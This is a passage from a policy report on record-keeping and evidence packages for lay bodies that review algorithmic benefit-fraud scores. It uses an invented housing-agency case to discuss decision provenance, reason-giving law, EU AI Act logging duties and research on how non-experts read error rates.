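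| **Decision-making:** deployment | Threshold, staff instructions and training material | Operations manager | What did caseworkers learn about the score's mistakes? |
| Use | Automatic log, plus the caseworker's reasons | Software and caseworker | Did anyone read the payslips? |
| Consequences | Stopped payments, arrears and appeal results | Payments and appeals staff | What happened to the people flagged? |
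| **Investigation:** audit | Test plan, data and findings | Auditor | Do the other records match what happened? |
| Disclosure | List of what the agency released or withheld, and to whom | Legal staff | Has the review body seen what the regulator saw? |

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish records about a system, such as contracts and test plans, from records produced as it runs. A reviewer needs both. The staff manual may require caseworkers to read a claimant's payslips before stopping a payment, while a reviewer may find from the logs that they rarely open them. Software can collect much of the second kind automatically, but a person has to write down reasons.

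Many proposals for accountable algorithms focus on explaining the model, usually by listing the factors that raised or lowered a score. Cobbe and colleagues think such explanations give regulators and courts too little information about the wider process. If the agency tells the hotel cleaner that irregular pay raised her score, she still does not know who decided to use irregular pay, whether the pay data were correct, or whether the caseworker considered her claim. Cobbe and colleagues base their alternative on administrative law. A judge reviewing an official's decision cannot observe the official's thinking, but can ask whether the official had the power to decide, considered the right matters and followed a fair procedure.

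### Objectives and the alternatives rejected

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a useful format for documenting objectives. Designers explain in writing what a system optimises and why, and keep updating the document while the system runs. The format comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, but they argue that it also suits other systems whose operators retrain them on new data, as the housing agency does.

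A Reward Report has six sections, covering basic details, the intent behind the optimisation, the institutions and people affected, the technical implementation, the evaluation and the maintenance plan. Designers have to:

- state the goal and justify their method against simpler ones, such as rules written by hand;
- list the measures that the software maximises, and say where these came from;
- list the measures they watch without maximising, such as differences between groups, and explain why these are not part of the goal;
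- describe known cases in which similar systems reached their target but defeated its purpose;
- name the standards the system must meet and the events that would make them revise the report;
- keep a changelog of what they altered, when and why.

The template asks for alternatives to the method more clearly than for alternatives to the goal. A body that can change the objective needs the rejected goals as well. The housing agency could have recorded three of them:

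- **The chance of any overpayment.** Managers rejected this because it would select many people who had misread a form and owed little.
- **The chance that the claimant lied.** They rejected this because old files rarely contain reliable evidence of intent.
- **The chance that the claimant receives too little.** They rejected this because recovered money pays for the investigations.

The third reason would probably interest a review body most because it is a funding choice that the city could change, whereas the second is a limit of the data.

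The changelog matters because retraining can alter what an objective does in practice. If the score sends investigators mainly to seasonal workers, they will find overpayments mainly among seasonal workers, and the next version will learn from those findings. Gilbert and colleagues cite predictive policing, where software directed patrols to areas with many recorded arrests and so produced more arrests there. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier paper on the idea, described the reports as documentation written in advance. The later version treats them as living documents, which are much better suited to a body that reviews running systems.

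Gilbert and colleagues filled in the template for several systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, whose designers helped them. The exercise raised questions such as which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. It showed that people can complete a Reward Report, but not that the reports help readers make better decisions.

### Thresholds, caps and overrides

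For each constraint, the agency should record its value, who set it, when, and which other values they considered. If a manager lowers the score threshold so that the agency flags 1,400 of 10,000 claims instead of 1,000, her record of the change should include her reason, the test results she saw, and the number of extra false flags she expected. Without that record, a reviewer cannot tell whether she accepted the extra false flags or did not know about them.

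Caseworkers override the score when they close a flagged file or investigate an unflagged one. The agency should log both kinds of override and the reasons for them. If caseworkers keep closing seasonal workers' flagged files after reading the payslips, they have found a fault that the model's developers may not know about. The agency should also log standing exceptions, such as a list of addresses that investigators skip, in the same place.

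The agency also needs records of unflagged claims to tell whether it is respecting a cap on wrongly flagged claimants. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims and investigators find nothing wrong with 600 of those flagged. To calculate the share of correct claims that were flagged, the agency also needs to know how many of the 9,000 unflagged claims are correct, which it can estimate only by checking a random sample of them. If it finds errors in 5 percent of the sample, about 8,550 of the unflagged claims are probably correct. The score has therefore flagged about 600 of 9,150 correct claims, or 6.6 percent, which would breach a cap of 5 percent.

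### Datasheets, model cards and decision provenance

Datasheets and model cards are short documents now commonly used to describe a model and its data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018. A datasheet explains why someone assembled a dataset, whom it covers, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses it does not suit. The housing score's datasheet should warn that the training data include only claims that investigators chose to open, so the model has learned nothing from the rest. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a year later, describe a trained model's intended use and how well it performs for different groups.

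Both are much easier to write than a full history of the system, but each describes a dataset or model at only one point in time. Gilbert and colleagues add that a model card does not explain why designers chose a particular learning method or what evidence would prove their assumptions wrong. Neither document would show that a claimant's wage data was wrong on the day the software scored her.

Organisations usually lose sight of data once it crosses a technical or organisational boundary, as Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) point out in *Decision Provenance*. They use the title term for records that trace the data behind a decision through every linked system, and then trace the decision's effects onward. Each time data crosses a boundary, the parties should record who sent it, who received it, when, on what legal basis and with what conditions. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*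 (2021) adds to this list how each system processed the data, how its operators had configured it, and what point in the workflow it had reached.

The cleaner's wage records might pass from a payroll firm to the tax office, then to the agency, and then to the vendor's software, which turns twelve monthly figures into a single measure of irregularity. If the payroll firm enters one month's wages late, a trace of these transfers lets the agency find everyone who works for the same hotel and correct all their claims. The trace also shows where the agency sent the resulting flag. If it sent a copy to the city's debt collectors, restoring the cleaner's benefit would not remove the flag from their files.

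Tracing every variable would be expensive. Chappidi and colleagues note that some mobile apps can generate gigabytes of audit data within minutes. The agency could start with the variables that most often push a claim over the threshold, and trace others when an appeal or incident raises doubts about them.

### One claim from input to consequence

The entries below are invented, but they show what a complete trail for the cleaner could contain.

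| Time | Entry | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | The payroll firm reports her June and July wages as one payment | Where some of the irregularity came from |
| 1 September, 02:10 | Version 4.2 of the model scores her claim at 86; the threshold is 80 | Which version, inputs and threshold produced the flag |
| 1 September, 09:14 | The caseworker's screen displays the score in red, with the words "irregular income"; the payslips are under another tab | What the official saw |
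| 1 September, 09:15 | After 50 seconds, and without opening that tab, the caseworker suspends the payment and enters "irregular income" as her reason | What the official did |
| 5 September | The cleaner receives no benefit and cannot pay her rent; the debt team receives a copy of the flag | What followed |
| 14 October | An appeals officer reads the payslips, finds all income declared and restores the payment | Whether the suspicion was correct |

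Because the agency kept the inputs and the model version, an analyst can rerun the claim with the wages in the right months. Suppose the score falls to 77, which is below the threshold. The late payroll entry then explains the flag, but 77 is still high for a woman who has declared everything, which suggests that the model also scores ordinary seasonal work too high. The payroll error needs a data correction, and the model might need a revision order.

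The caseworker's reason repeats the words on her screen, so it isn't evidence that she formed her own view. The 50 seconds don't prove that she failed to form one, because she may have already known the file or had the payslips on paper. A reviewer should ask her before drawing a conclusion. The agency also needs to keep a record of the screen's layout. If the screen had shown the payslips beside the score, she might have acted differently, and changing the screen would then do more good than reprimanding her.

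### Why reasons must date from the decision

Suppose the cleaner appeals, and the agency's lawyer says it stopped her payment because she had failed to answer a letter. If the record made on 1 September mentions only irregular income, American courts would not normally uphold a federal agency's decision for this new reason. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes 2026) traces the rule through three Supreme Court cases. In one, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds in its record. In another, *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), it added that they should look at the record that already existed, not one the agency assembled for the lawsuit. If the explanation is not detailed enough to review, the court can ask the agency to explain further.

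The Court restated the rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), limiting review to "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action". An agency may elaborate on its original reason later but may not add new ones. The Court thought this made agencies more accountable and spared opponents from having to respond to changing reasons.

EU law reaches a similar result by requiring institutions to state their reasons, under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Sytraval* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a statement of reasons must disclose the institution's reasoning clearly and unequivocally. It treated inadequate reasons as a defect whether or not the decision was lawful in substance. These provisions bind EU institutions, so a city agency's duty to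 give reasons would come mainly from national law.

Jennifer Cobbe raised a related problem with automated decisions in an earlier article on English law, which Brandes also discusses. An account of how a model reached its output does not explain why an official thought the decision was justified. Public bodies may be tempted to supply that justification afterwards, and the law may need a way for officials to show that they did not simply adopt the output.

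A review body should adopt only part of the American rule, because the body mainly decides what a system should do in future, and the agency may have learned good reasons for an objective after choosing it. The body should hear those reasons but keep them separate from the original ones. If the agency defends its objective by saying that large overpayments harm the city's poorest tenants, and nobody mentioned this when the project began, members can fairly ask what evidence the agency has gathered since.

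### Ten questions for a decision record

Cobbe and colleagues provide a method for choosing records but leave the exact format to later work. Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, proposes content for one kind of record, which documents how someone settled a question that was open to doubt. He calls a record sufficient if it is truthful and if someone with nothing else to go on, apart from the material it refers to, can put it to four uses:

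- **Explain** why the decision-maker reached the result.
- **Bound** the result, which means knowing what others may and may not conclude from it.
- **Re-derive** the decision, or see exactly why nobody can.
- **Challenge** it.

He derives ten questions from these uses by asking what a reader couldn't do if the record left each one unanswered. The answers below are for the cleaner's suspension, as a more careful caseworker would have recorded them.

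| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The score, version 4.2, indicated a possible overpayment |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Seasonal work could explain the irregular pay |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The score and twelve months of wages; no payslips yet |
| Who decided? | A named caseworker |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | The agency may suspend a payment while it checks income; two months' wages arrived together |
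| What was the result, and for how long? | A suspension of 14 days |
| What does the result not establish? | That she hid income or committed fraud |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | That the payslips are still missing |
| Can someone re-derive it? | The score, yes, from saved inputs; the caseworker's judgement, no |
| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | At the appeals office, for example because the wages are wrong |

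The seventh question is easy to overlook, but without an answer to it, a debt collector who receives a copy of the flag may think "suspended" means "caught cheating".

Brandes tested whether software can recognise an insufficient record. He wrote three imaginary records, about a label in a dataset, the release of an image and a change to a clinical trial's registry entry. From these he made 164 variants with one defect each. An existing format checker rejected all 51 variants with a missing section but accepted the other 113, which had empty answers, missing specialist fields or internal contradictions. Three further checks caught all 113, but Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, so the result does not show how well the checks would work on real records.

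The format checker accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were blank. The example records that Brandes published with his format in June also passed every check, although they consisted of template text. For example, the records for a dispute over a label and the approval of a piece of software gave the same generic instructions for bringing a challenge. If the designer of a format fills it in this way, busy caseworkers probably will too.

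He also examined 25 real records from the EU's Digital Services Act Transparency Database, where online platforms publish their reasons for removing or restricting content. The database's format covers who decided, on what facts, under which rule and with what result, but it has no dedicated field for why the matter was in doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it or how to challenge it. Platforms could have addressed those four points in the free-text fields, but only 2 of the 25 records touched on any of them. In 18 records, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

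The missing route of challenge is less serious than it looks, because the law requires platforms to include it in the notices they send to users, and Brandes did not examine those notices. He sampled only 25 of the 4.7 billion statements in the database, 23 of them from a single day. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes then checked its work. *Record Sufficiency* is an unreviewed paper by one author, based mostly on records he made up, and he did not test whether readers can do more with a sufficient record than with an ordinary one. The ten questions make a sensible checklist for the housing agency, but there is no evidence yet that using them improves decisions.

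### Why a false record can pass

Brandes falsified one of his imaginary records by changing a two-to-one split among human annotators over a label to unanimous agreement. The new record passed every check, and a reader would have found it specific and convincing. Checking software can compare a record's fields with one another, but not with what happened. The false record would be detected only if somebody compared it with a log that its author had not written.

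An accurate record of a bad decision is much more useful. In another variant, a system applied a rule for trials that had already started to a trial that had not. The format checks missed this mistake too, but a reader could find it by comparing the dates in the record with the rule.

The housing agency should therefore not rely on one person's word for any important fact. If a caseworker writes that she read the payslips, the document system should separately log whether she opened them. The agency could still leave something out of every record it controls, so the review body also needs records from outside the agency, such as the tax office's transfer logs, appeal decisions and claimants' own letters. Sending a digital fingerprint of each day's logs to an outside party would reveal later edits, but not events that the agency never logged.

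Record-keeping also changes how people work. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, in 21 countries. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. One said colleagues had become "more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping, and one described people changing data in bulk to meet performance targets and changing it back after the audit.

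Brandes cites the survey as evidence that respondents saw colleagues adjusting the timing of records, classifying events favourably and falsifying entries. But Chappidi and colleagues raise most of these as possibilities themselves, and the clearest example from a respondent is the account of the audit. The survey cannot show how common such conduct is, because participants came from an online recruitment platform, most had five years' experience or less, they were describing their colleagues from memory, and people who falsify records have good reason not to mention it.

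Chappidi and colleagues call the wider effect accountability capture. They adapt the idea from Philip Agre, who argued in the 1990s that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it, and that people then adjust to the tracking. For example, some office workers whose attendance was recorded tapped in with their badges and went home. If the housing agency's managers start counting how long each file stays open, caseworkers can leave files open while they do something else. A short written note on what the caseworker checked is harder to fake, though it takes longer to write.

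Staff also have a legitimate complaint about being monitored through records. In the survey, 47 respondents said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one spoke of an "Orwellian feeling". If logs show what a caseworker saw, managers can also use them to rank her against her colleagues. The housing law should bar managers from using these logs for routine performance reviews, but allow an investigation if someone appears to have falsified a record. Caseworkers will then have less reason to hide their mistakes, and the review body will get better evidence.

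### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires records for high-risk systems, which include many systems for assessing benefit claims. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 11 requires the provider, here the vendor, to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, much of which a review body also needs.

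| What the housing body needs | Nearest duty under the AI Act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the objective | The vendor documents what the system is designed to optimise, and the reasons for its main design choices | A list of rejected objectives, and the agency's own reasons |
| Thresholds and overrides | Automatic logs of relevant events | A caseworker's reasons for following or rejecting a score |
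| Origin of the data | The vendor documents where training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them | A trace of one claimant's data back to its source |
| Consequences for claimants | The agency monitors the system and reports serious incidents | Routine records of arrears and successful appeals |

Article 12 sets more specific rules for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for benefit scores, although someone whose benefits are suspended by mistake can lose her home.

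The vendor must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but the Act generally requires vendors and agencies to keep automatic logs for only six months, unless another law sets a different period. If the agency deleted its logs as soon as the Act allowed, most of the evidence would be gone before a body that reviews the score every two years could examine it. The housing law should require the agency to keep logs until the next full review and any related appeals are over. Data protection law limits how long organisations may hold personal data, so the agency should replace names with codes once a claimant's own right of appeal has expired.

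*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the July 2026 amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 but now begin in December 2027 for benefit systems, or in 2030 for many older public ones. A city that passes its own law now would have to write the record-keeping duties into that law and into the vendor's contract, because the agency cannot reconstruct in 2030 why its managers chose the objective.

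## Turning records into evidence that non-specialists can act on

After a year of careful record-keeping, the housing agency would have thousands of pages of contracts, test results and datasheets, and a log of every claim. The review body's 15 members, most of them without statistical training, might have two weeks of evenings to read before they vote. Someone has to decide what to include in their evidence package and in what order, and those decisions affect what members notice.

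### Useful information and six kinds of opacity

Cobbe and colleagues want the information that an organisation provides about an automated decision system to have four qualities:

- **Relevant** to the people who must answer for the system and to those who will judge it. Members deciding about irregular pay need to know how often it pushes honest claimants over the threshold. They don't need the specifications of the vendor's servers.
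- **Accurate**, which includes complete and representative. Ten case files can each be genuine and still mislead if the agency picked its ten best investigations.
- **Proportionate** in its level of detail. Totals answer most questions, and members can ask for a single claim's log when they doubt the totals.
- **Comprehensible** to the particular readers. A regulator's statistician and a claimant need the same facts in different forms.

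These qualities can conflict, because a complete account is rarely short. If the package covered only tests of the model, members would blame the model for a flag that began with a late payroll entry. But people can also hide information by providing too much of it. Cobbe and colleagues take this "transparency paradox" from work by Cynthia Stohl and others, and list six kinds of opacity.

| Kind of opacity | Cause | In the housing case | Remedy |
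|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Someone conceals information, often for commercial reasons | The vendor will not reveal how much irregular pay counts | Legal powers to obtain evidence |
| Illiterate | Readers lack technical knowledge | Members receive a table of model coefficients | A restatement in everyday terms |
| Intrinsic | The model does not reason as people do | Dozens of variables interact to produce one score | Tests of what changes the score |
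| Unwitting | Nobody thought to record it | No note explains why managers chose recovered money | Record-keeping from the start |
| Strategic | Someone deliberately presents it in an inaccessible way | The false flags against seasonal workers appear in a footnote to an appendix | An author other than the agency, and a page limit |
| Inadvertent | The writer did not consider the readers | Two tables use different totals without saying so | A trial with lay readers |

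A plain-language requirement, like the one in Canada's directive, mainly addresses opacity caused by readers' lack of technical knowledge. A short, readable report can still omit a figure that reviewers need.

Confusion among reviewers also tends to help the operator. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens during the US Supreme Court's discussion of *Chevron*, a technical case about air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." If members of a review body did the same, they would leave the agency in charge even if they had full power to overrule it.

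### Explanations, justifications and options

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) warn in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that "explanation" may mean different things in AI research and in law. In this report, an explanation describes how an outcome arose, and a justification gives reasons for accepting it. The explanation for the cleaner's higher score is that the cleaner's pay was irregular, and past investigators had often found undeclared work behind irregular pay. To justify the flag, the agency would have to argue that the money it recovers is worth the harm to honest seasonal workers.

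Members can check an explanation of the system's decision against logs and experiments, but they have to debate whether the decision was justified, and on that question a statistician's opinion counts for no more than a claimant's. The package should therefore separate explanation from justification. The sentence "the system selected her because irregular pay indicates risk" mixes the two, since it describes a correlation in the agency's files and also implies that the agency was right to act on it.

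Members can judge much of this without understanding how the software works. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a reviewer can check whether a decision rested on relevant information by looking at the variables the designers chose, the data used to train the model, and the inputs and outputs for a given claim. They think people affected by a decision care more about its purpose and results than about how the model works.

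Explanations are most useful to a review body when they locate the source of a mistake, because different sources call for different remedies. Landau and colleagues list several sources. The training data may be inaccurate, biased or irrelevant. The software may not reflect the law properly. The data about one person may be wrong, or correct but irrelevant. A caseworker may misread an unclear recommendation. A system that works with probabilities will also make some errors even when everybody does their job. Correcting the cleaner's wage record would fix one claim, while redesigning the caseworkers' screen might fix thousands. For the errors that remain, the body can only decide how many to tolerate.

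A body that can order changes needs a set of options with the predicted effects of each, which neither an explanation nor a justification provides. Suppose members decide that irregular pay is an unfair ground for suspicion and order the agency to remove it from the model. The retrained model might use the employer's name as a proxy for seasonal work, or it might start flagging single parents instead. Staff can estimate these effects by running past claims through each version of the score. The committees that develop American kidney allocation policy similarly receive simulations of a new formula before they vote on it.

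Landau and colleagues argue that designers should always consider not using an automated system, and should build in a way to stop using it later. The options should therefore include switching off the score, with an estimate of how many honest claimants caseworkers would wrongly investigate without it. Amsterdam had no such estimate for comparison when its pilot ended.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

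European law now has a standard for what makes an explanation of an automated decision intelligible. It comes from a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. According to the EU Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". When CK tried to enforce that decision, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

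In *CK contre Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU began by interpreting the word "meaningful" in the GDPR's requirement for meaningful information. The Dutch text uses a word for useful, the Romanian one for relevant, and the Spanish one that stresses importance, while the German and English words can also suggest that a reader can understand the information. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company can't meet the requirement with relevant information that a reader can't understand.

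The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court, neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step in the process is concise and intelligible enough. The Court added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

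The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The agency could tell the cleaner that her score was 86, that the threshold was 80, and that she would have scored 77 if the payroll firm had reported her June and July wages separately. She could act on that immediately by sending in her payslips.

An explanation can be easy to understand and still be false. The Vienna court said that the information CK had received suggested she was creditworthy, although the real profile had led to the opposite conclusion. The Court of Justice held that if there were two different results, the company would have to explain the difference. Anyone preparing evidence about the housing score should check that they are describing the version the agency runs.

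The company had also pleaded trade secrecy. The Court held that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests in each case. EU law does not allow a national rule, like Austria's, that generally denies access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Landau and colleagues would similarly stop American government contractors from using secrecy claims to frustrate challenges. If the housing score's vendor objects to including a page in the package, staff should mark the gap so that members know something is missing, and say who will rule on the objection.

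The ruling concerns one person's right to information about herself, so it applies to a review body only by analogy. CK needed to know what would have changed her own result, whereas the body needs to know what would change results for everybody. It also has to compare groups, which the ruling does not address. But varying the inputs works at both scales, and the reasons for rejecting a bare formula or an exhaustive account apply equally to 15 lay members and to one customer.

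### Norway's agreements of the 1970s

In the 1970s, Norwegian unions negotiated a duty for employers to inform non-specialists about computer systems. Early in the decade, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union to help its members assess the systems that employers were planning. In 1975 the trade union federation LO and the employers' confederation N.A.F. signed a general agreement on computer-based systems. English-language accounts usually translate it as requiring management to inform shop stewards in a well-arranged form, in language that non-specialists could understand, and early enough for the stewards to respond before management acted. Stewards also had access to the documentation.

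Under LO and N.A.F.'s *Basic Agreement of 1978* (1978), employees elected shop stewards for the computer agreement in addition to the usual ones. At each firm, the two sides had to discuss what personal information the employer could record and how it would keep and use it. Works councils had to hear of important changes in time to influence the final decision. Their members received the agenda at least three days before a meeting, with copies of the documents where possible. When a council voted, the minutes recorded the minority's position as well as the majority's.

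These were rights to take part in a discussion, and management could still decide. According to the newspaper article *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*, Nygaard said in New Zealand in 1980 that the main provisions were rights to information about new systems, to retraining and to participation in developing systems. The idea has lasted in a framework agreement on technological development and computer-based systems, one of the supplements to the 2022–2025 basic agreement between LO and Virke (2023), an employers' organisation.

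The texts show what employers promised, which is weaker evidence than a study of what stewards understood. Most usefully, they paired plain language with a reader whose job was to follow the subject. The housing body could copy this by training two or three members in advance to question the agency's figures, as long as the others still receive the package themselves.

### What experiments show about lay readers

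Much of the evidence in a review consists of error rates, which people find hard to combine. Suppose 8.5 percent of housing claims contain an error, and the score flags 47 percent of those claims and 6.6 percent of the correct ones. Few readers could say how likely a flagged claim is to contain an error. The same facts are much easier to follow as counts. Of 10,000 claims, 850 contain an error, and the score flags 400 of those 850. It also flags 600 of the 9,150 correct claims. So 400 of the 1,000 flagged claims, or 40 percent, contain an error.

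Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students a series of similar problems. The students reasoned correctly in 16 percent of cases with probabilities and 46 percent with natural frequencies. In their 1998 study of 48 doctors working on diagnostic problems, the figures were 10 and 46 percent. A 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs confirmed the benefit but found a smaller average gain of about 20 percentage points, from 4 percent with probabilities to 24 percent with natural frequencies. Because about three-quarters of answers were wrong even with natural frequencies, the package should print the result alongside the counts so that members don't have to calculate it.

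Labels and layout also affect how well people understand error figures. Data scientists usually report errors in a confusion matrix, a four-cell table that compares predictions with what turned out to be true. For *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices*, Hong Shen and colleagues (2020) interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 to find out what confused them, then tested several redesigns on 483 online participants, using an algorithm that predicts reoffending. Replacing general terms such as "false positive" with words from the case improved understanding. Among the new layouts, flow charts helped most because they showed people which direction to read in. For the housing body, the "false positive" cell should read "correct claim, investigated anyway".

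Measures of fairness are harder still. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Debjani Saha and colleagues (2020) surveyed two groups of lay people, one of 147 and one of 349. They described fairness rules through everyday decisions such as hiring and asked participants to apply them. Participants with more education did better. A rule requiring equal rates of wrongly rejected candidates was harder to understand than one requiring equal rates of acceptance. Those who understood a rule better tended to like it less, and some who misunderstood it seemed to apply their own idea of fairness instead. A vote to adopt a fairness measure could therefore reflect misunderstanding as much as support. In Amsterdam, where the choice of measure determined who bore the model's mistakes, members would have needed to see each measure expressed as a number of people.

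Letting readers experiment with a system's inputs is more promising. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Interactive displays, which let participants change an applicant's details and see the result, improved comprehension more than displays of the algorithm's inner workings did, but took longer to use. Better understanding did not increase trust in the algorithm, which is reassuring for a review body that needs to stay sceptical.

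Showing people a model's inner workings can even make them worse at spotting its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, is one of the few direct tests of this transparency paradox. In a series of pre-registered experiments with 3,800 participants, people who saw a simple model's workings could predict its output better but were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The researchers suspected information overload.

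Most of these participants worked alone at a screen for less than an hour, whereas members of a review body can ask questions and have days to think. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries that came closer to those conditions. Each jury had 18 members of the public and met for five days. Jurors compared three imaginary systems in four settings, and the most accurate system offered the least explanation. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys for transplant. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy, partly because explanations could help people learn from a decision and help staff spot bias.

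The juries show that lay people can work through a technical trade-off and reach different conclusions in different settings. They do not show that jurors could predict what a real system would do, and the jurors did not consider benefit claims. The trade-off was also somewhat artificial, since a simple model is sometimes as accurate as an opaque one.

### The contents of the package

A package on irregular pay could have nine parts. The review body's own staff should write it, and the agency should be able to correct factual errors and attach a short reply.

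| Part | What it contains in the housing case |
|---|---|
| 1. The question, on one page | Whether irregular pay should stay in the score; what opened the review; what the body may order, and by when |
| 2. Decision pathway | A flow chart from payroll data to a suspended payment, drawn from the stage-by-stage records, with each human choice marked |
| 3. People affected | How many people the score covers, what a suspension costs them, and statements from claimants and caseworkers |
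| 4. Error counts by group | Wrong flags and missed errors, in numbers of people |
| 5. Sample cases | Twelve files without names, drawn at random |
| 6. Options | No change, two or three revisions, and no score at all, with the predicted effects of each |
| 7. Uncertainty | Which figures are estimates, how far they could be out, and what nobody knows |
| 8. Dissenting view | One page by an expert who disagrees with the staff's analysis |
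| 9. Index | Where to find the full record behind each figure |

Parts 1 to 8 could fit into about 20 pages, an estimate of how much a working person can read carefully in a few evenings. A review body could adjust this limit after its first review.

The error counts would look like this if 500 of the 10,000 claims came from seasonal workers:

| | Seasonal workers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 500 | 9,500 |
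| Correct claims that the score flagged | 60 of 460 | 540 of 8,690 |
| Claims with an error that the score missed | 20 of 40 | 430 of 810 |

Among people with correct claims, 13 in 100 seasonal workers face an investigation, compared with 6 in 100 other people. But nine out of ten wrongly flagged people are not seasonal workers. The package needs to include both the rates and the counts. A member who saw only the rates might think that fixing irregular pay would solve most of the problem, while one who saw only the counts might dismiss seasonal workers as a small part of it.

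These figures also differ in reliability. The agency knows exactly how many flagged claims turned out to be correct, at least if its investigators were right, but it can only estimate how many errors the score missed. If it checks one in ten of the unflagged claims, it will open only 42 files from seasonal workers. Finding errors in two of them gives the estimate of 20, but if it happened to find one or four, the estimate would be 10 or 40. The share of wrongly flagged seasonal workers would stay at roughly 13 in 100 in either case. The page on uncertainty should state that members can trust the figure for wrong flags but should not base an order on the estimate of missed errors among seasonal workers.

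The predictions for each option should be treated the same way. Rerunning old claims assumes that claimants, caseworkers and employers will behave as they did before, and that investigators would have found the same errors in files they never opened.

Staff should choose sample cases carefully because one vivid story can influence members more than a table. Members will remember the cleaner who lost a month's rent through no fault of her own. Staff should draw three files at random from each of the four outcomes: correct claims that were flagged, correct claims that were left alone, claims with errors that were flagged, and claims with errors that were missed. Beside each file, they should print how many other claims had the same outcome. Members would then also read about people whose undeclared income the score caught or missed.

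To write the dissenting view, the outside expert needs the same data as the staff and enough time to rerun their tests. An expert with neither could offer only general doubts. If no expert disagrees with the staff, the page can set out the best objection that the agency or a claimants' group has raised.

### Testing whether members understand

Asking members whether they have understood is not enough, because people can overestimate their understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. Their ratings fell after they tried to write out how each device worked. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient nods but goes home without understanding the instructions. Some therefore ask patients to repeat the advice in their own words, a technique called teach-back.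 It is less common than it should be. When Dean Schillinger and colleagues (2003) recorded consultations with diabetic patients who had difficulty reading health information, doctors checked understanding of a new concept in only 12 of 61 visits.

The housing body could test its package in a similar way before each vote.

1. Each member restates the trade-off, alone and without looking at the package. Suppose one option is to raise the threshold for a flag. A good answer would be that about 170 fewer people with correct claims would face an investigation, and the agency would miss about 50 more errors. The exact numbers matter less than knowing who gains, who loses and roughly how many they are.
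2. Each member predicts the effect of a change that the package does not describe, such as raising the threshold only for seasonal workers. Fewer of them would be wrongly flagged, and the score would miss more of their errors. The analyst then runs the change and shows members the result.
3. Staff read the answers without names. If more than three of the 15 members get the direction of an effect wrong, staff rewrite the relevant page and explain it again before the vote.

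The prediction is the harder part, because a member can repeat a sentence from the package without understanding it. The prediction also tests the package. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies test systems for misunderstandings between developers and lay users before launch. Staff could similarly try the package on a few residents who do not sit on the body.

A test like this could easily be misused. Saha and colleagues found that comprehension rises with education, so requiring members to pass before voting would exclude some of the claimants whom the city recruited for their experience. Poor results should be treated as a failing of the package and never held against a member. An agency might also use repeated failures to postpone an order, so the law should allow one rewrite and then let the vote go ahead. The test should not include questions about which option is best, because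 a member who understands the trade-off perfectly may still reject the agency's view of it.

### Packages too long to use

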